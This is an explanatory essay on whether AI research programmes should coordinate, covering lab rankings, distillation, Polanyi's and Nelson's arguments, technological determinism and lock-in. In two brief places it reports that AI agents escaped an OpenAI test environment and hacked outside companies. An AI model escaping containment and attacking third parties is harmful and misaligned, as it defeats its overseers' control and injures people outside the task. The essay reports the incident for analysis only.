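# Coordination among AI research programmes and its effect on the direction of progress

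## What coordination among AI research programmes means

A handful of rival companies, a few governments and thousands of university groups carry out the world's AI research without a common plan. Each research programme (a body of AI research under one management or funder, such as a company's laboratory or a state initiative) chooses its own projects and pace. Together, these choices can produce a result that none of the programmes would have chosen.

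On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which the research institute Epoch AI scored as practically level with the best model OpenAI was selling. Competition explains how the company could do both. In a July petition, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies blamed "intense competitive pressure" for keeping any one laboratory from slowing down by itself. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that pacing the technology was in everyone's interest. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, but all would do better if all held back.

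Such statements are easy to make, and a company that enjoys its lead has good reason to say that only its rivals keep it from slowing down. Even so, the pace of AI that summer resulted from several companies' decisions without anyone choosing it, and at least two of those companies had said publicly that a slower pace might be needed.

### Pace and direction

Pace is how fast AI capabilities advance, and direction is which of the possible methods, abilities and safeguards research goes into. Either can change without the other. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies, and Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Such a pause delays the next model but does not, on its own, change how anyone builds it.

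A change in the direction of AI progress can be seen in how developers divide their computing power. They make a model in two stages: pre-training, in which it learns from a very large body of text, and post-training, in which they refine it, often by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67% to 7%. The pace of progress did not keep changing along with this shift. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change of pace to a single month, April 2024, when the best score on its index of capabilities began growing 90% faster, and most of the move to post-training came later.

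The pace and direction of progress cannot be fully separated. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and owe much of their skill to post-training. A fruitful change of direction will often raise the pace too, so anyone who proposes to steer one has to explain how that would affect the other.

Coordination is any arrangement by which programmes deliberately adjust their research to one another. Companies that copy each other's products can move in similar directions for years without coordinating.

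### The programmes and the gaps between them

Among American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, followed by Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The frontier here means the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not they have been released. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok) and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is also a startup. The six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

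Governments test AI models, restrict inputs such as chipmaking machines, and instruct companies, but no government laboratory appears among the leaders in the public rankings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models from rival countries and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The US and Dutch governments block the sale of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Chinese government told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying one of Nvidia's top chips, to protect China's chip industry.

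Universities contribute to the companies more than they compete with them. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 (CAISI, 2026), and Epoch AI lists Tsinghua as a co-developer of an earlier model in the company's GLM series.

By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests that the firm Artificial Analysis runs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives it 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. The field looked much closer in July, when Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) scored Anthropic's best model at 61, OpenAI's at 59 and Moonshot's at 57. The two sets of scores come from different versions of the index, so the increase in the gap from 4 points to 18 does not measure how far Moonshot fell behind.

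Epoch AI's index covers more developers on one scale. It fixes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. These are scores for models released in the first half of 2026, as Epoch AI recorded them:

| Developer | Country | Model and month of release | Score | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.3 | closed |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5, June | 161.0 | closed |
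| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | 155.1 | closed |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark, April | 154.6 | closed |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max, May | 153.2 | closed |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2, June | 152.7 | open weights |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6, April | 151.4 | open weights |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April | 149.7 | open weights |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta, April | 148.9 | closed |

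Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, while customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The margins of error are wide (158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 149 to 160 for GLM-5.2), so the order in the middle of the table means little. The order also changes on other measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the March standings on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers: Anthropic 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494, OpenAI 1,481, Alibaba 1,449, DeepSeek 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer about 53 times in 100, compared with about 61 times in 100 against DeepSeek.

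The leading American AI companies are weeks or a few months apart. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Every frontier model on the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours puts the current gap at six and a half months, and Ahmed reports that it could reach nine.

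Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary more widely. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January, but warned that the true gap is larger because developers have unreleased models. For skill at attacking and defending computer systems, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months as of October, while the British government's AI institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can aim at public tests, knowingly or not, so the larger estimate is probably more accurate.

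How far a follower appears to be behind the leader depends on which earlier frontier model one picks for comparison, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* This is because models come out every few weeks or months and almost never have equal scores. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored between two closed models from 2025, GPT-5 Pro (150.5, October) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.4, November). It was therefore eight months behind when compared with GPT-5 Pro and seven when compared with Gemini 3 Pro. Both figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's level. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level may be different, because it depends on chips, talent and how much AI itself speeds up the work.

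### Influence without agreement

AI research programmes influence one another's work even without formal agreements. The oldest way is through publication, and developers now withhold some findings because they could help competitors. Globaia reports that when METR, an independent evaluator, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Releasing a model's weights shares more than a paper can, because others get the finished model. Most Chinese developers release their best models this way, and people build on them around the world, including in the United States.

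Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. Qian warns against reading too much into such examples, and the net flow is towards the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

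AI programmes are more closely linked than their rivalry suggests, because they share chip suppliers, training text and benchmarks. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, much of it in rented data centres abroad. Chips are scarce, so each one that a programme buys or rents is unavailable to the others. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and the big Chinese platforms block other companies' crawlers, so Chinese and American laboratories largely pre-train on the same, mostly Western, internet. When programmes all report results on the same tests, they have reason to improve the same abilities, though Stanford HAI notes that evaluations meant to last years now saturate in months.

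Imitation of released products may be the strongest channel. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares it to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others work hard to do it too. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

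Imitation can also be mechanical. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is the injured party's account, but the size of the effect is consistent with it. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Epoch AI doubts that copying and spillovers can close the rest. A developer that distils a rival's model also follows some of the rival's direction, because it acquires the abilities the rival chose to build.

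### Forms of coordination

Deliberate arrangements run from slight to total, and a sensible way to rank them is by how much independence each programme gives up.

Sharing information is the least demanding form of coordination. The Frontier Model Forum, which rival developers run jointly, publishes briefs on common problems. One of them, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), explains how distillation works and separates authorised uses from hostile ones. Governments also share information, on a larger scale. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a common review of the evidence. The review makes no policy recommendations, and no participant has to change any research because of it.

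Programmes that share priorities agree on which problems most need work, but each still chooses its own projects. For example, several developers might each promise a fixed share of their computing power to safeguards. An outsider would have trouble checking such a promise today. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Globaia, Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached conclusions.

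Division of labour requires more coordination, because each programme takes a different problem and relies on the others for the rest. This works only if they share their results, including those that would help a competitor.

Common standards govern how programmes work, whatever they work on, such as which tests a model must pass before release or which incidents a developer must report. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Each company wrote its own, so the frameworks become a common standard only where a law or an agreement applies the same terms to all. A few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

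A common speed limit is a rule on pace that binds every developer at once. It addresses the prisoner's dilemma that a company faces when it considers slowing down alone, since its rivals could gain by continuing at full speed. The signatories of the July petition want Washington to help bring about such a limit. The fullest form of coordination is a single joint project, in which programmes pool their staff, computing power and results under one management. This would end both the rivalry among its members and their separate attempts at the same problem.

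The ranking does not reflect how each form of coordination would affect research. Shared priorities could redirect much research without slowing any of it, while a speed limit could slow every programme without restricting what it studies. The effect also depends on who takes part. A strict rule among three American companies would leave out Chinese developers, who are four to nine months behind on most of the estimates above.

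People hold four main views on coordination among AI research programmes. Some want many independent programmes, because nobody knows in advance which line of research will succeed. Others think competition determines the direction of research whatever anyone plans. A third group wants programmes to agree on what to research, and a fourth wants them to agree on how fast to proceed. These groups disagree about how much competition speeds AI up, whether it widens or narrows the range of research, whether developers follow deliberate plans at all, what earlier coordinated research programmes achieved, and whether rivals can make an agreement and keep it.

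## The case for many independent programmes

People argued about whether to coordinate research long before there were AI companies. In Britain in the 1930s and 1940s, a group of left-wing scientists wanted society to plan its science. One of their opponents made the best case for leaving research unplanned.

### Planned science and its critic

J. D. Bernal, a Cambridge crystallographer and a communist, made the fullest case for planning. In his essay *The Social Function of Science*, followed by a book of the same name in 1939, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger, slavery, disease and war persisted only because political and economic systems were out of date. He thought scientists could help to end these evils by deliberately working towards that goal. According to Pielke's *In Retrospect* (2014), he believed the Soviet Union was already using science as it should be used.

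The planners wanted less control than this admiration suggests. Bernal wrote that scientists cooperate on the basis of advice, not orders. According to Times Higher Education's *Selling science short* (1995), his allies conceded that the civil service could never administer science. They wanted people with an understanding of both science and social needs to name priority areas and balance basic and applied work. Several AI programmes that agreed on shared priorities would be doing something close to this.

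Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian chemist who had moved to Britain when the Nazis came to power, thought that even this was impossible. He had visited the Soviet Union in 1935, and according to Fehér's *Science and Liberalism*, the state's corruption of genetics there particularly horrified him. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he explained his alternative by imagining many helpers who have to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as they can. If they divide up the pieces and work separately, hardly any of one person's pieces will fit together. If each gets a full set and works alone, the team will do little better than its best member. They speed up only when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because everyone can then see what each newly placed piece makes possible. If a director decides every move, the team can do no more than the director could alone.

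Polanyi thought science worked the same way, with publications carrying knowledge as prices do in a market. When a scientist publishes a result, each reader knows things nobody else does, such as what their own equipment can do or which neighbouring problem the result has made easier. Each then picks a next problem, ideally neither too hard nor too easy, and publishes in turn. A planner who wanted to do as well would have to collect all this private knowledge, and collect it again after every publication. Times Higher Education traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no person or group has the knowledge needed to run an economy.

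Polanyi called this "co-ordination by mutual adjustment", a confusing term because nobody arranges it or agrees to anything. He still wanted science to have authority. Scientists can judge work in neighbouring fields, and he expected these overlapping judgements to decide who got posts, grants and space in journals.

Polanyi's evidence was weaker than his theory. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were panellists on the BBC programme the Brains Trust when they were asked about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. Within months, the atomic bomb was one. Polanyi concluded that nobody can steer basic research towards uses that nobody can foresee. That is fair in Einstein's case, but the bomb itself came out of a large, centrally directed project.

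Polanyi also described an attempt at planning that he had taken part in. In the summer of 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. The work ended a year later with a circular letter. One of the recommendations was for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody mentioned it to Polanyi, who was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. He thought the episode proved that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do spontaneously, but it seems to show only that a committee with no money to give out and little faith in its own lists will change nothing.

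A bigger obstacle to applying Polanyi to AI is that he expressly set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories, and most frontier AI research happens in companies. Fehér notes that he thought social direction of applied science was harmless and might even be necessary. She adds that his jigsaw analogy shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it is harmful.

The part of the argument about knowledge does apply to technology. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* points out that Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, was still looking for uses for it in 1964. Many American women lost their jobs as operators to automatic telephone switches, but a government that had blocked those switches would also have delayed the digital ones that came later. Policymakers who want to favour good kinds of AI would have to foresee what each kind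 makes possible, which even inventors usually cannot do.

### Several attempts at once

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, made a different argument, which works for engineering as well as for science. When nobody knows which design will succeed, it can pay to try several at the same time. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the example that Nelson used in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and only a test flight will show whether the design is a good one. A good design, which has a 40% chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Building more prototypes raises the chance that at least one is good:

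| Prototypes built at once | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |

Developing two prototypes takes less time and money than developing one, even though the air force discards one of them. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

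Scherer pointed out that Nelson never considered building the prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three tries, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any row of the table, but takes 65.7 months. Building three prototypes at once is better only if saving a month is worth more than about $540,000. So a large part of the advantage of parallel research is speed, which people who think AI is already moving too fast will not count as a benefit.

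Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, listed the conditions under which parallel efforts are most clearly worthwhile: the advance sought is large, there is real doubt about which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI easily meets the first two. Small experiments on new methods meet the third, but training a frontier model meets it much less well, because the trial itself is a large part of the expense.

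Suppose five AI laboratories work independently on a problem, such as how to make a model reliably honest, and each has a 20% chance of solving it. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. If they all make the same attempt, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 20% however many laboratories take part.

The gain therefore depends on independence, meaning that one laboratory's failure doesn't change the chance that the others will fail. Real cases lie between the extremes. Suppose that all five build on the same basic idea, which has a 40% chance of being right, and that if it is right each laboratory has a 50% chance of making it work. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 39%. Adding more laboratories with the same idea hardly helps, because that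 chance can never exceed 40%. A single laboratory with a different idea would raise the chance of success more than another fifty with the same one.

### The argument applied to AI

In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor and the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking each other and that models were becoming more specialised. He presented this as good news in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He thought it refuted the fear that one AI would improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. In Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) he credited competition among five major American companies with bringing out "the best in everyone".

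The overtaking continued in 2026, so Sacks described the market correctly. But his inference is about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, and the evidence predates that point. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that employees of the leading companies warned in July 2026 that automated AI research might be close.

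In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) defends competition mainly as a protection against error and tyranny. He compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted under full Church control in 1501. If everyone depends on one system, everyone shares its blind spots. With many systems, people can use each developer's AI to check the others', and those defending ordinary software get tools as well as those attacking it. Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. He thinks that rivalry between closed developers already makes a monopoly much less likely, and that open-weight models make one less likely still.

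That argument is about who holds power, and it would stand even if every laboratory followed the same line of research. Five nearly identical models with five owners are no better than one at finding new ideas, but a customer whom one company refuses or overcharges can go to another, and no owner can dictate to the rest. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* makes a version of this argument when it rejects the idea that a small set of experts should decide what is best for humanity. Smaller developers use it against proposals for a slowdown. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is six months behind the best and says that a freeze would hand the market to whoever was ahead when it began. Bellamy's employer, like Meta, would gain from the policy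 he prefers, but he may still be right.

Supporters of dispersed power disagree about how far to disperse it. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a ranking for building web pages in July 2026, Sacks called this concerning and argued for light regulation so that America would keep its lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He evidently wants an American winner. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sympathises with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) attacks a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which the most safety-minded companies race ahead, pause among themselves when AI becomes truly dangerous, and release a safe system just before the others catch up. Buterin sees little practical difference between this and open nationalism,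 since in both cases a few people decide that they are the good side and must therefore win. He has only medium confidence in all of this, and his objection to coordination within a small club has much less force against a rule that binds everyone.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It weighs the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power, and finds the overall balance very unclear. Its tentative guess is that a merger would be bad because it would concentrate power. This is an argument against a single joint project, but it has little bearing on agreements that leave the programmes separate.

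### A shared danger is not a shared discovery

In Nelson's example a failed prototype costs $10 million and hurts nobody else. The air force needs one good design, so only the best result matters. With dangerous technology the worst result may matter more. Suppose that each of five laboratories has a 5% chance of losing control of an AI system in a way that harms everyone. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory loses control is 23%, whereas five copies of one attempt would carry a 5% risk. Independence therefore raises the chance of an accident as well as the chance of a discovery. Harm has already spread beyond one developer. In July 2026, agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment broke into other companies.

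Naam answers that many AIs can catch and contain a bad one, so the total risk is not simply the sum of the risks from each. That could be true of fraud or hacking, where defenders can repair the damage, but it does not help if the first failure is irreversible. Naam accepts this, and says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with people who want a slowdown is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is.

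Polanyi's theory also gives little reason to oppose a slowdown. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it." He allowed that people might abhor the progress of science and stop whole branches of it, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics. Limiting the size of every training run takes far less knowledge than picking the best line of research, which takes knowledge that nobody has. His argument is therefore much stronger against agreements on what to research than against agreements on pace. The case for a common limit depends less on his theory than on how much competition speeds AI up and whether rivals can keep an agreement.

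### Rivals may not be independent

Programmes with different owners may still pursue the same ideas. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, observed that rival researchers draw on the same public knowledge and often know the same possible approaches to a problem. Today's AI developers also share chip suppliers, training text and benchmarks, and some train on each other's outputs. The similar scores that reassured Sacks are what one would expect if the companies were all pursuing much the same approach, although different methods can also produce similar scores.

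Polanyi's and Nelson's arguments are also in tension. Polanyi's helpers have to see each other's work, and the more they see, the less independent their attempts become. In his account this does no harm, because scientists get credit for originality and so each looks for a different piece to place. But a company can earn more by copying the piece a rival has just placed. The extent of such copying in AI has to be measured, and it determines whether five laboratories' combined chance of success is closer to 67% or to 20%.

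A single owner can also try several approaches. DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and took five of them further. The American government backed five ways of producing material for the atomic bomb and carried four of them into production. Scherer notes that its advisers ranked the centrifuge among the two most promising methods in December 1941, and that the government cancelled the centrifuge plant within a year because the method had proved intractable. A manager who had relied entirely on that ranking might have failed, which is Nelson's point, but the government had deliberately backed several methods.

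If research programmes have separate owners, no one person can close every line of research at once. This protection matters most if managers of joint programmes tend to settle on a favourite approach too early, and the record of earlier coordinated programmes is the best evidence on whether they do.

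## The case that competition fixes the direction whatever anyone plans

Polanyi thought that nobody could shape science because nobody knows enough to do it. Some scholars of technology reach a similar conclusion by looking at competition. In their view, a company or state that declines a useful technology loses ground to one that adopts it, so the technologies that survive are the ones that help their owners win, whatever anyone intended. If they are right, an agreement among AI programmes on what to research would change little, because members would drift back to profitable research or a programme that never joined would overtake them.

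### How competition selects

Technological determinism is the family of claims that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics use the term more than supporters do, mostly to dismiss an argument. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of it by proposing a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism, which works much like natural selection. Groups differ in their tools and in how they organise work around them, and some combinations make a group richer or stronger in war. Those groups grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, while the others shrink or change their ways, so the result can come about without anyone wanting it.

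The speed of this process depends on the size of the advantage. If one of two equal companies adopts a method that lets it grow 5% a year faster, it will be twice as large as the other after 14 years. With an advantage of 1%, that takes 70 years, so a company can make the less profitable choice for a generation and survive. AI developers have much less time because the leading ones are so close together.

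For Dafoe, the most important condition is the scale of analysis. Over centuries and whole continents, competition has time to remove the groups that chose badly. This can be true even though historians who study a few years in one industry find engineers, customers and regulators arguing over outcomes that could have been different.

The mechanism also needs rivals close enough to do harm. Japanese gunsmiths made firearms in large numbers in the late sixteenth century, but after the Tokugawa family united the country and closed it to most foreigners, its rulers let gunmaking dwindle for some two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Japan in 1750 therefore shows only that a society can decline a powerful weapon while nobody threatens it.

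A rule that binds every rival would also weaken the mechanism, because a company that held back would lose nothing to the others. Dafoe's theory is therefore a much better argument against restraint by a single developer than against a common rule, provided that rivals can keep to the rule.

Companies often use the determinist argument to defend their own choices. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* that technology has no preordained direction, and that it has increased inequality largely because of what companies and other powerful actors chose to do with it. Businesses reply that they must automate to stay competitive. Gans writes in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that the two economists answer by pointing to countries where workers have more power, which made different choices and still have globally competitive businesses. Gans finds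 that compelling, though he rejects their pessimism about AI. The comparison shows that competition leaves some choice about how to use technology. It is weaker evidence of choice over what to invent, because companies in all these countries can buy much the same machines.

### What simultaneous discoveries can show

If the state of knowledge determines what people discover, different people should keep making the same discoveries independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases of this. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Adams and Leverrier both predicted the planet Neptune in 1845, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented the telephone in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know in advance what it will be.

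Some cases on the list are less simultaneous than others, such as the laws of heredity, credited to Mendel in 1865 and to three botanists in 1900. A 35-year gap hardly affects the question of whether a discovery was bound to happen, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding what to fund.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so only the discoveries made once need explaining. The hypothesis is hard to refute, because nobody has a reason to repeat a discovery once it is well known. A single discoverer therefore doesn't show whether others would have made the same discovery.

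In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) identified a larger gap in the evidence. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders reduce the number of people working on a problem to avoid duplication, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Merton also thought that others would eventually repeat the work of a genius, but that it would take a considerable number of them. So even if discoveries are inevitable in his sense, their timing depends on how many people are paid to work on them.

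Lists of famous cases also cannot show how common independent discovery is. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) reviews attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a project's life. Structural biologists usually deposit each protein model confidentially before publishing, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. This was true of 2.9% of proteins. Disputes at the American patent office over who invented something first involved only about 0.02% of successful applications.

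Clancy calculates that if somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of making a given discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is 54% to 67%. But important problems attract more people. In one study, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that major advances are likely to happen whoever works on them, but that the smaller ones that build on them may not. Discoveries whose importance nobody can see beforehand are the most likely to be missed.

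This estimate assumes that the chance stays the same every year, and nobody knows whether it does. Wars provide a more direct test, because they cut scientists off from each other. After the First World War began, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the subjects that the two sides worked on grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might have helped. A Soviet mathematician helped him, because mathematicians there had worked on such problems a lot. The superpowers' fierce rivalry did not make their mathematicians study the same things. Competition probably has more control over the direction of AI research, where results affect profits within months.

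### Capabilities that arrive eventually

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the long-run form of the argument as the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to this conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He repeated the conjecture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

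The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, which many different machines could provide. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture would be false if some possible technology were so difficult that people never managed it however long they tried, or if people kept doing research but never developed something important that they could have. Bostrom doubts the second would happen because general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

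The conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will be developed, and the delay can be long. Hot-air lanterns flew in China many centuries before the first people went up in a balloon in 1783. Wheeled suitcases became common only after the 1970s, although suitcases and wheels had both existed long before then.

Someone who accepts the conjecture can still think that plans matter. Bostrom allows that directing funds one way will bring some capabilities sooner, and he thinks the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses an earlier Bostrom paper, from 2002, which judged that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect the rate of development and perhaps the sequence.

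Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive of bans. Opposition did not stop nuclear power as a whole, but it plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them very expensive to develop. Opposition was also partly why those kinds lacked large commercial potential, so that lack doesn't show that they were never exceptions to Bostrom's rule. Whether a technology will be profitable depends on what the public will tolerate as well as on how it works, and a determinist who treats profit as a fixed property of the technology has assumed much of the conclusion.

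### How an early lead can last

A capability that was bound to arrive may still take one of several forms. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which. His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn how to improve it.

Suppose that two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each gets 10 points from their favourite or 7.5 from the other, plus one point for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Here is one possible start:

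| Adopter | Natural favourite | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2nd | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3rd | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4th | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5th | A | 13 | 8.5 | A | 3 |
| 6th | B | 11.5 | 11 | A | 4 |

The sixth adopter prefers B by 2.5 points, but A's three-adopter lead is worth more than that, so they choose A. Everyone who comes later will also choose A, and its lead can only grow, a situation called lock-in. Neither technology was better at the start, and nobody made a mistake. If three more people who liked B had happened to arrive early, the whole market would have gone to B.

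Until either technology is three adopters ahead, A's lead over the other goes up or down by one at random with each arrival. Lock-in is certain eventually, and in this example it takes nine arrivals on average. A's chance of winning starts at one-half, rises to two-thirds if the first adopter chooses it, and reaches five-sixths with a lead of two. In general, lock-in comes when the lead, multiplied by the value of each earlier adoption, exceeds the strength of people's preference for the other technology. The outcome is easiest to change before a lead has built up.

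The losing technology can even be the better one. In another of Arthur's examples, all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and gains one point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 points and gains three with every ten. After 100 adoptions, A would be worth 20 points and B would be worth 34. But the first adopter chooses A because 10 is more than 4, each later adopter does the same as A's lead grows, and nobody ever tries B.

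A sponsor could correct this by paying each of the first twenty adopters of B the difference. The payments would start at 6 points, shrink to almost nothing and total 63. If the sponsor waited until 100 people had adopted A, the next adopter would need 16 points to choose B. The sponsor would also have to know in advance that B improves faster, and Polanyi argued that planners do not have that kind of knowledge.

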